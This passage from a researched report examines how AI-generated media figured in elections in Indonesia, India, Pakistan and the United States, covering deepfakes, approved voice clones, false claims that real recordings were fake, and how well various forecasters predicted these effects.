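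The label did not address the main objection. A retired officer who had grown up under Suharto told Chen he feared that Suharto's ideas were becoming popular again, not that people would think the dictator was alive. Golkar's share of the vote rose from 12.3% in 2019 to 15.3%, but the party belonged to the coalition behind the winning presidential candidate, and nobody has measured how much the video contributed.

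Prabowo's side also used AI to get around Indonesia's ban on children appearing in political campaigns. A television commercial for him showed AI-generated children instead. A spokesman for his party said he could understand why some viewers had thought the children were real. The commercial praised Prabowo, but it was more deceptive than the Suharto video.

Indonesia's 2017 election law makes it an offence to attack another candidate, which gave campaigns a reason to flatter their own instead. According to Thai PBS World, campaigns defended their AI makeovers as harmless and not an attack on anyone.

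### Deceptive fakes in Indonesia

In Indonesia, playful fakes came first. When The Jakarta Post (2023) reported fears of AI election hoaxes in June 2023, YouTube already had dozens of songs in Jokowi's cloned voice. In October, someone altered a speech he gave in English in the United States in 2015 to make him seem to speak Mandarin. The fake appealed to people who thought he was too close to China. The original post disappeared quickly, but copies spread through messaging services, according to APSN (2024).

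The most prominent hostile fake was a recording that appeared in late January 2024. In it, Surya Paloh, a party chairman who backed the presidential candidate Anies Baswedan, seems to scold Anies for his poor polls and debate performances. The recording made Anies look like Paloh's puppet.

Two other fakes were just as deceptive but helped the candidates they showed. A video of Anies giving a speech in Arabic, a language he does not speak, got more than two million views and much praise in mainly Muslim Indonesia, according to Briefly's *'One-sided war'*, an AFP story. A similar video of Prabowo speaking Arabic was made from a speech he gave in Indonesian.

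Muhtadi and Wihardja (2024), in *Deepfakes and Selective Belief*, measured how many people had come across two of these fakes and how many believed them, which researchers rarely manage. Interviewers visited 2,020 voters in 34 provinces in November 2023 and revisited most of them between 2 and 9 February 2024. On the second visit they played both clips to everyone.

| Fake | Had already seen or heard it | Thought the event was real |
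|---|---|---|
| Paloh scolds Anies | 23.2% | 17.6% |
| Prabowo speaks Arabic | 18.6% | 28.2% |

The 23.2% exposure that Muhtadi and Wihardja call low equals about 48 million people across the electorate, and the Paloh recording had been public for less than three weeks. Some respondents may have confused it with news reports about it, but even half that number would be a large audience. The flattering fake also convinced more people than the hostile one.

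Belief followed political loyalty. People who had said in November that they were likely to vote for Anies were less likely to believe the recording that damaged him. They had stated their preferences before the recording existed, so it can't have caused them. Supporters of Prabowo's two rivals were also less likely to believe that he had spoken Arabic, though this result was statistically weaker.

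The survey allows an estimate of the largest effect the recording could plausibly have had. If people who had already heard it believed it at the same rate as everyone else, then 0.232 × 0.176, or about 4% of voters, had both heard and believed it. Even if all of them had switched from Anies to Prabowo because of it, Prabowo would have won about 54.5% without the recording and still avoided a run-off. The real effect must have been much smaller, since many of the believers never intended to vote for Anies.

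Mafindo, an Indonesian fact-checking organisation, recorded 1,292 pieces of political disinformation in 2023, about twice the 644 it recorded in 2019, according to Rumah Pemilu's *Disinformation Turbulence Ahead of the 2024 Elections*. Yet Mafindo's co-founder, Aribowo Sasmito, told Reuters shortly before the 2024 vote that disinformation had been limited compared with the 2019 election. Both could be true if there were more hoaxes but each spread less widely. Neither the count nor Sasmito's comparison distinguishes AI fakes from other disinformation. Three election observers told Reuters that they had not seen AI used for misinformation at scale.

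### Cloned voices and dead leaders in India

India voted in stages between 19 April and 1 June 2024, and 642 million people took part. In the two months before voting began, Indians received more than 50 million calls in cloned voices, according to a WIRED article that Nieman Lab quotes. That is one call for every 19 eligible voters, and 2,000 times the highest estimate of the number of fake Biden robocalls in New Hampshire. Politicians had approved the Indian calls, which were part of what WIRED called a $60 million business opportunity.

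AI was still a tiny part of campaign spending. DGAP cites an estimate that parties spent $50 million on AI-generated material out of $16 billion in total, or about 0.3%.

Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who calls himself the Indian Deepfaker, was one of the best-known suppliers. In FairPlanet's *Deepfakes have penetrated India's general election*, he said his company had once sent personalised messages from a party leader to a million party workers within hours. The leader had approved the messages, so they didn't misrepresent the leader's opinions, but workers might well have thought the leader had recorded them personally.

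Parties also recreated the voices of dead leaders. In the southern state of Tamil Nadu, the official account of the AIADMK party posted a speech in the voice of its former leader Jayalalithaa, who died in 2016. The speech endorsed the party's current candidates, according to Index on Censorship. The media firm Muonium recreated the voice of her great rival M. Karunanidhi, who died in 2018, from speeches he made in the 1990s, when his voice was stronger. The voice of the late singer Mahendra Kapoor was also recreated for a new version of a song.

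### Fakes that attacked Indian politicians

India had hostile fakes too. Shortly before voting began, videos appeared to show the film stars Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh criticising the prime minister, Narendra Modi. Both stars complained to the police, but the videos had already received millions of views on Facebook, X, Instagram and WhatsApp, according to Digital Narratives' *Artificial intelligence has a starring role in India's 18th general elections*. The videos fit the forecast of hidden, hostile AI better than anything else in the campaign, although they impersonated actors rather than candidates.

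Some of the attacks came from parties. During a state election in late 2023, Congress, the main national opposition party, circulated a video in which a leader of the rival BRS asked voters to choose Congress. The BRS called it a deepfake, according to *Deepfakes dominate as India's election season unfolds*. Other attacks were jokes. Memes that put the Congress leaders Rahul and Sonia Gandhi in unflattering scenes got millions of views, according to Outlook India's *Deepfakes Take Center Stage In India's Elections*, but few viewers can have mistaken them for real footage.

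The best-known dispute over a politician's words concerned a cheapfake. In April 2024 a clip spread that seemed to show Amit Shah, the home minister, promising to abolish the quotas that reserve jobs and university places for disadvantaged castes. Somebody had cut up a real speech about quotas for Muslims. Tech Policy Press' *The Era of AI-Generated Election Campaigning is Underway in India* describes how Shah accused Revanth Reddy, a Congress chief minister, of being behind it. A false claim about how to vote needed even less technology. A viral message told Indians they could cast a "challenge vote" if their names were missing from the electoral roll, and the Election Commission had to explain that they couldn't (Southern Voice, 2025).

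### How common AI fakes were in India

The Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which ran the Indian fact-checkers' WhatsApp tipline, had reviewed hundreds of audio and video files by August 2024, according to the World Economic Forum (2024). These files can't show what share of all fakes were made with AI, because users sent only suspicious clips and the unit did not accept images.

The computer scientist Kiran Garimella came closer to measuring the share of content made with AI. For *Generative AI and Political Discourse* (Garimella), about 400 people from three villages in central and northern India donated data from more than 1,000 WhatsApp groups. WhatsApp marks messages that people have passed on repeatedly as "forwarded many times". Garimella examined by hand about 2,000 items that carried this mark between August and October 2023, and found that fewer than a dozen, or under 0.6%, were made with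 AI.

The few AI items included pictures of a supposed new railway station in the city of Ayodhya and a muscular Hindu monk who spouted hatred of Muslims. The station pictures were deceptive, as forecasters had usually predicted, but forecasters had not usually predicted fakes that made the country look better.

The evidence is limited because the donors were volunteers, Garimella could not reliably recognise AI-written text, and the data ends about six months before the election, when the tools were worse and campaigning had hardly begun. But it covers private messages, which the worldwide lists of fakes mostly miss, and nothing in it suggests that those lists overlooked a large number of fakes.

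India already had a serious misinformation problem without AI. *Images and Misinformation in Political Groups* (Garimella and Eckles, 2020) found that around 13% of the images in Indian political WhatsApp groups before the 2019 election were known misinformation. In 2018, false rumours about child kidnappers led mobs to kill more than 20 people. Indian executives had good reason to rank misinformation first in 2023, even if AI added little.

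Garimella attributes the low figure to distribution. Modi's party, the BJP, had spent years building a network of WhatsApp groups and already had people to write for them, so it gained little from using AI to produce more material. Even with this advantage, the BJP lost its majority in 2024 and needed allies to stay in power.

### Imran Khan's voice from prison

Pakistan's most popular politician, the former prime minister Imran Khan, spent the campaign for the election of 8 February 2024 in jail. In December 2023 his party, PTI, held an online rally at which a clone of his voice spoke for about four minutes. The party wrote the speech from notes Khan had passed to his lawyers, and labelled the voice as AI in a caption. After the vote it released a victory speech made the same way. Candidates backed by PTI had to stand as independents and won more seats than any party, but their opponents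 formed the government.

Khan's case resembled that of the Californian candidate with laryngitis more than anything the forecasters had described, because AI let him speak when he otherwise could not. But someone also used AI against him, in a fake video that showed him announcing that PTI would boycott the election, according to The Kashmir Monitor (2024). The false withdrawals in Bangladesh a month earlier had used the same tactic, but it may have been more dangerous in Pakistan because PTI had taught voters that an AI-generated clip of Khan could be a genuine party message. Voters could no longer reject a clip just because it sounded artificial, and had to check whether it came from the party.

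### Why makers kept their use of AI open or flattering

For *Generative Propaganda*, researchers interviewed 37 people in Bangalore, Delhi and Mumbai between 3 and 21 June 2024, just after voting ended. Unlike the Taiwan interviews, these included influencers, consultants and advertisers who made propaganda themselves. The researchers sorted AI portrayals of candidates by whether the AI use was obvious and whether the portrayal was favourable. The table gives their name for each type, with examples from India, Indonesia and Pakistan.

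| | Obviously AI | Hidden AI |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | "Soft fakes": Prabowo's cartoon, Modi as a dancing rapper | "Auth fakes", which the politician approves: speeches dubbed into other languages, greetings in a cloned voice |
| Hostile | "Deep roasts": two Indian opposition leaders in a film scene about failure | "Deep fakes": Paloh scolding Anies, Khan announcing a boycott |

The researchers use "deep fakes" only for the last type, which is much narrower than the word's meaning here. Indian fact-checkers and journalists, like those in Taiwan, had expected mainly this type. Nilesh Christopher, an Indian technology reporter, told the researchers that "everybody thought deepfakes were going to have this scorched earth future", but he had seen mostly voter outreach and memes.

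Some fakes fit the scheme badly. The videos of Anies and Prabowo speaking Arabic were favourable and hidden, but there is no evidence that either man approved them. The film-star clips insulted Modi but not the stars. Still, the table shows that forecasters had concentrated on one of four possibilities.

The makers gave three main reasons for keeping to the others, one of which was the law. After a fake video of the actress Rashmika Mandanna caused a national scandal, Modi said deepfakes should be banned, and Jadoun stopped work because he thought his business was finished. He later signed a pledge with other suppliers and put a visible watermark on his videos. He also refused more than 50 requests to alter audio or video to damage politicians, including some for pornography. An influencer had become more careful about facts after an arrest.

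Makers also had a reputation to protect. Balram Vishwakarma, who had turned a popular Instagram page into a marketing business, said that nobody in his small industry would hire him if they caught him doing something shady.

The third reason was that deception often added nothing. The consultant Ritwick Shrivastav said he had deliberately made a picture of a candidate look "more cartoony", because people who understood the message did not care whether the image was real. For the same reason, Prabowo's cartoon could help him without fooling anyone.

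These explanations come from people who had an interest in seeming responsible, and the researchers paid the Indian interviewees. Jadoun's 50 refusals show that customers wanted hidden attacks, and less scrupulous suppliers may have accepted the work. But one observation supports the makers' explanations. Indian fact-checkers saw fewer clips made with ElevenLabs software after the company introduced a fee of $1 a month. Almost anybody could afford the fee, but paying it linked the user to an identifiable account.

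The explanation also fits the American midterms of 2026. If makers in India and Indonesia avoided hostile fakes partly because the law punished attacks on candidates, hostile fakes should be more common where the law allows them. American politicians find it very hard to win defamation cases, and most of the well-known AI advertisements of 2026 were open attacks. The use of AI was often obvious in all three countries, but whether the fakes flattered candidates depended on local conditions. Legal risk also does little to deter people who are abroad or anonymous, which is why China could publish hidden, hostile fakes in Taiwan despite a law that threatened their makers with prison.

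Some uses of AI went almost unnoticed because attention was on fake videos. One influencer said that paid posters in India used ChatGPT to reword the same message many ways so that fact-checkers would not recognise a campaign. Goldstein and colleagues had foreseen this tactic, but mainly from foreign states, and here the customers were Indian.

### Who saw it coming

The forecast that AI in elections would mainly be hidden and hostile was wrong for Indonesia and India. Such fakes appeared in both countries, and a large audience heard at least one of them, but the most prominent uses were those that parties ordered, approved or published themselves. No one has counted all the AI content in either country, so this judgment relies on observers' accounts. It is consistent with the worldwide finding that half of the WIRED cases were not deceptive.

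The assumption that large, poorly protected electorates would suffer most can't be scored, because the result depends on whether it referred to misinformation in general or to deceptive AI. India may well have suffered more than most countries from misinformation in general, as it had before AI. But the evidence on deceptive AI is against the assumption. The United States accounted for nearly a third of the WIRED cases, although four times as many people voted in India. Reporters probably missed more cases in India, but Garimella's sample suggests that they did not miss widespread use of deceptive AI.

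Hardly anyone predicted that parties would openly use AI to praise their own candidates. Nadia Naffi, who studies deepfakes at Université Laval in Quebec, told Rappler (2024) that researchers had anticipated the political misuse of AI but had not predicted what happened in Indonesia "in exact terms". Katie Harbath, who formerly ran election policy at Meta, was surprised by how quickly Indonesian campaigns had adopted the tools. The World Economic Forum came closest, warning that an AI-generated campaign video could influence voters even if it was labelled as fabricated. But its concern was videos that set off protests or violence, and Golkar had already published its Suharto video that month. Ilya Mouzykantskii had predicted bulk AI phone calls, but for a different country.

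Forecasters could have learned from an earlier case. In February 2020 the BJP released campaign videos of its Delhi leader, Manoj Tiwari, which it had altered with AI so that he seemed to speak English and Haryanvi, a regional language he didn't speak fluently. The party made the videos to win votes in the city's election, which it lost heavily. Eight months later, American reporters were still asking why deepfakes had not appeared in politics.

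## Real recordings dismissed as fake

Most forecasters worried about fakes, but a few expected real recordings to be dismissed as fake. This could happen even if nobody made a convincing deepfake, because voters only had to know that deepfakes existed.

### How the excuse works

*Deep Fakes*, the article in which Chesney and Citron predicted a tipped election, also described the liar's dividend, the benefit liars get from being able to dismiss real evidence as fake. For example, a minister caught on a genuine recording asking for a bribe could say that somebody made it with AI. The excuse requires no software, but it works only on people who know that software can imitate a voice. Chesney and Citron therefore argued that the dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes. The minister's supporters will be the most willing to accept the excuse, since people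 tend to believe what pleases them.

Chesney and Citron forecast that some people would "try to escape accountability" by denouncing authentic recordings, and that such liars would "become more credible" as the public learned about deepfakes. They also warned that the public "may have difficulty believing what their eyes or ears are telling them". This last claim is much broader and gets its own verdict, because a politician getting away with a lie about one recording and voters coming to doubt all recordings can each happen without the other.

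### Before the 2020 election

Some experts considered false denials a bigger threat than fake videos. In October 2019 Deeptrace Labs, a company that worked on detecting deepfakes, reported that it knew of no disinformation campaign that had used them. Henry Ajder, who co-wrote the report, said the "more tangible threat" was that people could use the idea of deepfakes to make real things look fake, according to MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn’t the deepfakes themselves* (2019). Sam Gregory of WITNESS, an organisation that helps people document human rights abuses, told the magazine that activists in Brazil feared a video of a police officer killing a civilian would no longer be enough to start an investigation.

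In *Deepfakes’ biggest threat to the 2020 US election isn’t what you’d think*, Solsman (2020) reported that experts did not expect a deepfake of a candidate to disrupt the vote, but wrote that the mere existence of deepfakes was enough to disrupt it. Kathryn Harrison, the founder of a coalition against deepfakes, made a forecast specific enough to score, telling Solsman that the key risk was "a true video that will pop up in late October" whose authenticity nobody could prove.

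That forecast was wrong. The closest match was a set of emails from a laptop that had belonged to Hunter Biden, which the New York Post began publishing in mid-October 2020. More than 50 former intelligence officials suggested that Russia might be behind the release, and newspapers later authenticated many of the emails. But the case involved emails rather than a video, and the officials suspected Russian spies rather than AI. Neither fake videos nor false denials played much part in the election, so it didn't show which was the greater danger.

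### Gabon

Writers on the liar's dividend often begin with Gabon. President Ali Bongo had been abroad for medical treatment since October 2018, and some people thought he was dead. The government announced that he had had a stroke, then released a video of his New Year's address. Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019) reported that he blinked about 13 times in the two-minute video, less than half the usual rate. Bruno Ben Moubamba, a politician who had twice run against Bongo, called the video a deepfake. A week after its release, soldiers attempted a coup and failed.

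Of the experts Mother Jones consulted, Hany Farid thought something looked wrong with the Bongo video, while Deeptrace thought it was probably genuine. MIT Technology Review later reported that forensic analysis had found no manipulation. MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* attributes Bongo's odd appearance to make-up, poor health and cosmetic surgery.

The soldiers behind the coup apparently believed that the man in the video was Bongo and that it showed how ill he was. According to Internet Without Borders' *Gabon*, their statement condemned those who were putting on show a patient who had lost many of his physical and mental faculties. This casts doubt on Gizmodo's report that false claims of a deepfake had helped to spark the coup. Gabon is an example of people doubting a genuine video, but nobody used the deepfake claim to escape blame for anything.

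### Politicians who denied real recordings

A clearer case came from India in April 2023, when K. Annamalai, who led the BJP in Tamil Nadu, released two recordings of the state's finance minister, Palanivel Thiagarajan. In the first, a poor-quality 26-second clip, the minister seemed to accuse members of his own party of amassing illegal wealth. In the second, he seemed to discuss the influence of the chief minister's son. South First's *‘Desperate attempt by blackmail gang,’ says PTR; deems new audio a ‘deepfake’* (2023) reports that Thiagarajan accused a "blackmail gang" of fabricating the clips.

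Experts who tested the two recordings for Rest of World's *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes* (2023) judged the second authentic but could not determine whether the first had been tampered with. Thiagarajan's denial does not seem to have helped him much, because about two weeks later he was moved from the finance ministry to information technology.

A politician who calls a recording fake may be telling the truth. About 20 days before Tamil Nadu's state election in 2026, a YouTuber released a recording in which A. Raja, a member of parliament from the chief minister's party, seemed to call the chief minister unfit to lead. Raja said it was fabricated and sent the YouTuber a legal notice, according to South First. Nobody has established whether the recording is real. If it is fake, Raja was its victim and the case should be counted with the last-minute fakes.

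In Ghana's 2024 campaign, the governing party's candidate for vice president, Matthew Opoku Prempeh, promised small-scale miners that the government would return their confiscated excavators. Illegal mining has ruined many of Ghana's rivers and forests, so a video of the speech caused an uproar, and his team said it was doctored. Journalists had several videos of the speech from different angles, and he said the same words in each. The broadcaster GHOne asked two sign language interpreters what the interpreter on stage had signed, and they gave different answers.

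The journalists then turned to the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, a network of forensic specialists run by WITNESS. Four teams examined the footage and found no sign of AI. Agunwa and Cobbinah (2025), who describe the case, add that Ghanaian politicians also had a simpler way to discredit real news. Newsrooms had begun to stamp "FAKE NEWS" on forged news graphics, and party supporters put the same stamp on real ones they disliked.

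The best-known denial came from Donald Trump, who wrote on 11 August 2024 that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to create a photograph of the crowd at her rally at Detroit's airport four days earlier, and that the crowd "didn't exist". The local news site MLive had estimated the crowd at 15,000 people (CBS News, *Trump falsely claims Harris campaign used AI to fake crowd in Detroit*). Journalists from several news organisations had filmed and photographed it (Los Angeles Times, *Trump, railing about crowd sizes, falsely claims a photo from a Harris*, 2024). An image expert consulted by Czopek found no evidence of AI in the photograph (*Donald Trump is wrong*, 2024).

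Trump was denying evidence that his opponent was popular, whereas the liar Chesney and Citron describe is hiding his own misconduct. Trump's denial was also easy to refute, because thousands of people had been at the event. Calling a recording fake should work better when it is the only one of a private conversation and there is no independent witness, as in Tamil Nadu.

Courts are harder to persuade that a real recording is fake. In 2023, Tesla's lawyers, defending a lawsuit over a fatal crash, argued that filmed remarks by Elon Musk from 2016 might be deepfakes because famous people are frequent targets. The judge called the argument deeply troubling and ordered Musk to testify under oath, according to Βλαχάκης (2026), in *«Είναι AI»*.

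Officials can cast doubt on recordings without denying any particular one. After riots in France in October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign leaders of spreading AI-generated images of the violence. He did not say which images he meant (Popular AI, 2026, *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence*), so nobody can check the accusation.

### How common the denials were

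The only published figure comes from WITNESS itself. Agunwa, who manages its Africa programme, and Cobbinah, a Ghanaian news editor, wrote that a third of the cases sent to the Rapid Response Force in 2024 involved politicians falsely claiming that real content was AI-generated.

This does not mean that a third of all disputed recordings were real, because the Force takes on some of the most difficult cases, according to WITNESS's *Expression of interest*, a form for recruiting new members. Journalists can debunk a clumsy fake on their own, but they need help when a politician firmly denies a real recording. Agunwa and Cobbinah also do not give the total number of cases. The Force examined dozens of clips in its pilot project, according to GIJN. If the caseload in 2024 was similar, a third would be perhaps ten or twenty denials worldwide, in a year with 74 national elections. Many others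 may never have reached the Force.

Experts cannot always tell whether a recording is real. In Digital Watch's *Deepfakes for good or bad?*, Gregory described three recordings that the Force had examined. Two turned out to be real, including one that a politician had dismissed as AI-generated. The third was a walkie-talkie conversation in which a military leader called for the bombing of civilians. The experts could not determine whether it was genuine, a result that would help a guilty leader as much as a successful lie.

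### Experiments on denying a scandal

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments that tested whether denials work, run between February 2021 and November 2022 with 15,287 American adults. Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some read a transcript and others watched the video. The experiments then randomly varied the politician's response, which was invented.

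Besides silence, they tested two kinds of denial. One suggested that nobody can be sure what is true any more. The other blamed the politician's opponents and tried to rally supporters. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. For the two experiments that used both formats, the table shows how much each denial raised support compared with silence, in standard deviations.

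| Denial | Transcript, February 2021 | Transcript, November 2022 | Video, February 2021 | Video, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody can be sure" | 0.19 | 0.24 | No clear gain | No clear gain |
| "My opponents did this" | 0.15 | 0.21 | No clear gain | 0.14 |

Denying a written report worked well. In February 2021, 44% of participants who read the transcript with no response from the politician opposed the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a denial. Even supporters of the other party became less hostile. But denying a video helped in only one of four tests.

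The politicians who denied a transcript did not mention AI but called the story false and misleading, as politicians did long before deepfakes. Only the video tests match the liar's dividend as defined here, and their results are weaker.

Even against written reports, politicians may gain about as much from a plain denial as from blaming misinformation. A third experiment compared both kinds of denial with an apology. Blaming misinformation raised support by 0.10 standard deviations more than the apology did. A plain denial raised it by 0.05 more, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and the difference between the two denials was also too small to be reliable. In another experiment, a fact-checking correction after the denial removed its small benefit.

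The experiments may overstate the effect in real life, because participants heard the denial straight after the scandal. They may also understate it, because the politicians had left office and had few devoted followers. The largest gap is that Schiff and colleagues did not test sound without pictures, although both recordings that Thiagarajan denied were audio. They also finished before cheap voice cloning reached the public, so they could not test how people respond to denials once cloned politicians' voices are familiar.

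The claim that liars would become more credible as the public learned about deepfakes has slight support. The share of participants who had never heard of the technology fell from 22% in February 2021 to 8% in November 2022, and over the same period one kind of denial began to work against video. But the second experiment took place just after the midterms, when partisan feeling was high, and recruited people through a different survey company. Either difference could explain the change.

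Chesney and Citron's forecast about denials was partly right. Within a few years, politicians in several countries had dismissed genuine recordings as AI fakes. But no documented denial has saved a politician in an election, and nobody has measured whether such denials became more believable after 2022. In *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (May 2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno warned voters to expect false claims of deepfakes. Ten weeks later, Trump falsely claimed that a photo of Harris's crowd in Detroit was AI-generated.

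### Did voters stop trusting real evidence?

The broad claim is harder to test because it concerns people's trust in recordings in general. The best experiments are in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022). In spring 2020, the researchers showed about 1,400 Americans a video of an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real film and half saw a deepfake version. Half of each group also saw a warning, placed above the clip, that computers could now make people appear to say things they had never said.

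The warning made people doubt both versions without helping them tell the two apart. Among those who watched the deepfake, the share who thought it was fake rose from 24% to 35%, and the share who were unsure from 32% to 39%. That autumn the researchers repeated the test with 1,925 people and real footage from 2002, in which the Republican Mitt Romney promised to protect a woman's right to choose abortion. The warning again made people more likely to call the video fake, and it changed what they thought Romney's position was.

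Such warnings were common. A March 2021 search of five popular American news sites found 11,700 articles that mentioned deepfakes, 62.5% of which used words such as "threat" or "danger". The forecasters may therefore have caused some of the distrust they predicted. But people in the experiment read the warning seconds before the clip and were then asked whether it was fake, and a headline read a month earlier probably has less effect. Warned viewers of the deepfake also ended up near the middle of the scale, which indicates uncertainty rather than disbelief.

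Schiff and colleagues found no evidence that a single false denial reduces trust in the media, compared with silence. Only 23% to 33% of the participants who saw no denial said they trusted the media, so trust was already low. It was also falling before most people had used an AI generator. In Gallup's yearly poll, the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of trust in the mass media fell from 45% in 2018 to 34% in 2022, then slightly more slowly to 28% in 2025. Gallup asks about news organisations, though, and people who distrust them may still believe a video.

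Surveys about deepfakes mostly measure worry. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), a British survey published shortly before that year's general election, found that 90% of people were concerned about deepfakes, and that more of them feared scams than being misrepresented. The public therefore knows enough about deepfakes for a liar's excuse that a recording is fake to make sense, but the survey doesn't show how many people would reject a genuine one.

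By 2026 there were more cases of people doubting real footage without any prompting from a politician. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, describes people who reject real material because they think it is a deepfake. That year, during the war with Iran, people also doubted real footage of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. A trick of the light at a press conference seemed to give him a sixth finger, a familiar flaw in early AI images, and rumours spread that he was dead.

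Netanyahu responded with a video from a café, holding up both hands so that viewers could count his fingers. Many decided that this video was AI too, and asked why his cup stayed full after he drank from it. One detection program rated the genuine video 96.9% likely to be AI, Βλαχάκης reports. In a smaller case in September 2025, a glitch in a Trump video set off claims of a deepfake, according to EBU Spotlight's *Trump video glitch triggers deepfake claims and health concerns*.

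Before the US midterms, Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Axios that the main harm from AI media was that bad actors could dismiss something real as a deepfake, rather than that people would be duped. Ajder had said much the same seven years earlier. Sarah Kreps added that constant vigilance is tiring and people may start to assume that everything is fake until proven otherwise.

Chesney and Citron's broad claim cannot be scored, because they wrote only that the public "may" have difficulty believing its eyes. If they had forecast that voters would stop trusting any evidence, they would have been wrong as of November 2026. The video tests suggest that most people still believed what they saw, at least in 2022, and no later survey shows a general collapse of trust in recordings. A milder forecast, that people would doubt genuine footage more often, fits the experiments and the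 cases from Gabon to Israel, but nobody has tracked how often this happens.

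## The forecasters who expected little change

A smaller group of forecasters expected AI to have little effect on elections. They were mostly right about 2020 and 2024, but new technology doesn't decide most elections, so anyone who always predicts little change will usually be right. The 2024 record is a harder test of the reasons they gave.

### Sceptics before the 2020 election

The security company Nisos made the most precise of the sceptical forecasts. Meneses reports that it did "not anticipate widespread deepfake use in disinformation campaigns in the near term", which it said included the 2020 election cycle. The forecast was correct. According to the company's summary of the work, its researchers had searched ordinary and hidden websites for people selling deepfake services, which were sensible places to look.

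In August 2019 Camille François, of the research company Graphika, gave Axios a reason to expect few deepfakes from well-funded propagandists. She said they "don't do fake stuff" because it is inefficient, and steal or reuse divisive material instead (*Why the deepfakes threat is shallow*).

Jeffrey Westling, of the free-market R Street Institute, sent a statement to the June 2019 House hearing where Schiff and Citron described their scenarios. In *Testimony on Deepfakes before the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence* (2019), he compared deepfakes to Photoshop. In 1990, the year Photoshop went on sale, Newsweek predicted that people with something to hide would no longer need to worry about photographers. Westling argued that society had adapted instead. Clumsy edits with an extra hand became a joke and taught people to be careful, and newspapers adopted codes of ethics to win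 back readers' trust. He thought society would "very likely" adapt to deepfakes too, without broad legislation, and he asked Congress to educate the public to speed this up.

Westling's forecast can't be scored because it has no date and no measure of adaptation. Many states also passed laws, so nobody can observe how society would have adapted without them. Later evidence on his remedy is mixed. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow found that warning people about deepfakes made them doubt real footage as well. In 2026, people who had learned to check for extra fingers used that test on a genuine video of Netanyahu.

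Westling's account of why people believe what they see online has held up better. He argued that people judge an item by who shared it and whether it fits what they already think, so a realistic video has little advantage over a crude picture or a story. The experiments of autumn 2020 support him, since a made-up scandal deceived people no more as a deepfake than as text.

Tim Hwang, the sceptic in the 2018 bet, wrote a threat assessment for CSET in July 2020. He distinguished crude fakes, which anybody could make with ready-made tools, from tailored fakes of a particular person. He thought detection software could largely contain the crude ones. He expected tailored fakes to be the greater threat over time, but thought they would be limited by the need to avoid being traced, the time it took to train a model, and the supply of training footage.

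These constraints fit 2020 well. Two of them disappeared when ElevenLabs let anyone clone a voice from a few recordings. The fake Biden robocall was both tailored and easy to make, so Hwang's two categories had merged. He also seems to have trusted detection too much. Facebook's detection contest had produced poor results a month before his forecast, and platforms have since left candidates' AI images unlabeled.

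Keir Giles, a British specialist on Russia, called deepfakes the "dog that never barked". He thought people had heard so much about them that nobody would be fooled. Stanford CIS's *All's Clear for Deepfakes* disputed both his verdict and Hwang's. Giles's reason proved wrong in Indonesia in February 2024, when more than a quarter of voters believed the fake of Prabowo speaking Arabic, despite years of coverage of deepfakes.

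### Sceptics after ChatGPT

In February 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he expected chatbots to flood the internet with propaganda or pose as people's friends "to a very limited degree or not at all". He argued that one prolific opponent of vaccines already wrote more than most people would ever read, so a million imitators would add little. He also argued that people who discovered that a friend of a year was an advertising bot would turn against the advertiser. He guessed that most such bots would promote cryptocurrency scams.

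Alexander did what few forecasters had done and gave probabilities, all for 2030:

- Fewer than 10% of his readers will say that they had a good friend for over a month who turned out to be a chatbot, or probably was one: 95%.
- His readers' median estimate of the share of secret chatbots among the Twitter accounts they follow will be 5% or less: 85%. It will be 1% or less: 60%.
- No AI will be able to write blog posts as good as the better quarter of his own: 45%.
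- Humans will write most of the ten leading political blogs on the platform Substack: 90%.

None of his five forecasts has reached its deadline, so none has a Brier score yet. If his probabilities are well calibrated, the expected score for each forecast is p(1 − p), where p is the probability he gave. That averages about 0.15 over the five, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% every time. None of the five concerns elections. His broader expectation has no date, but no known operation from 2024 used false friends, and users of Velez and colleagues' secretly persuasive chatbot became less willing to recommend it, as his argument about backlash implies.

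In March 2023 somebody leaked Meta's language model LLaMA, which the company had meant only for researchers, and many experts expected a surge of scams and disinformation. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who later coded the WIRED cases, doubted it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The LLaMA is out of the bag*. They noted that models only slightly weaker than LLaMA had been public for years without one documented case of malicious use outside a research study. Harmless misuse, such as students cheating, was turning up everywhere, so they thought malicious use would have turned up too if it were happening.

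They proposed a test: if reports of malicious use stayed absent for the next few months, people should rethink the risk. The reports came later than that. Journalists exposed DC Weekly in December 2023, and OpenAI described its first five cases in May 2024. They doubted that the "tidal wave of disinformation" in their subtitle would come, and they were right about 2024. They also thought that personalised conversation was probably the biggest threat from language models. Hackenburg and colleagues later found that conversation made a model much more persuasive but that personal details hardly mattered.

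In October 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier published *Misinformation reloaded?*, the fullest sceptical argument before the 2024 elections. They expected "at best modest effects". They argued partly from how little misinformation people read. If misinformation makes up 1% of what people read and reliable news 99%, and AI makes reliable news 1% more appealing, misinformation would have to become 99% more appealing to gain as many readers. If its share is 5%, it would have to become 19% more appealing. They concluded that AI would have to help misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it helped reliable news before the balance shifted towards misinformation. But the calculation covers everything people read, and one story that reaches a few thousand voters could decide a close election.

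Two months later, RAND's *Deepfakes Aren't the Disinformation Threat They're Made Out to Be* (2023) said the danger "always seems just around the corner".

| Forecast | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nisos: no widespread deepfake use in disinformation campaigns through the 2020 election | Hit | A few clips appeared, most of them openly fake |
| Westling: society will adapt without broad legislation | Unscorable | No date or measure, and many states legislated |
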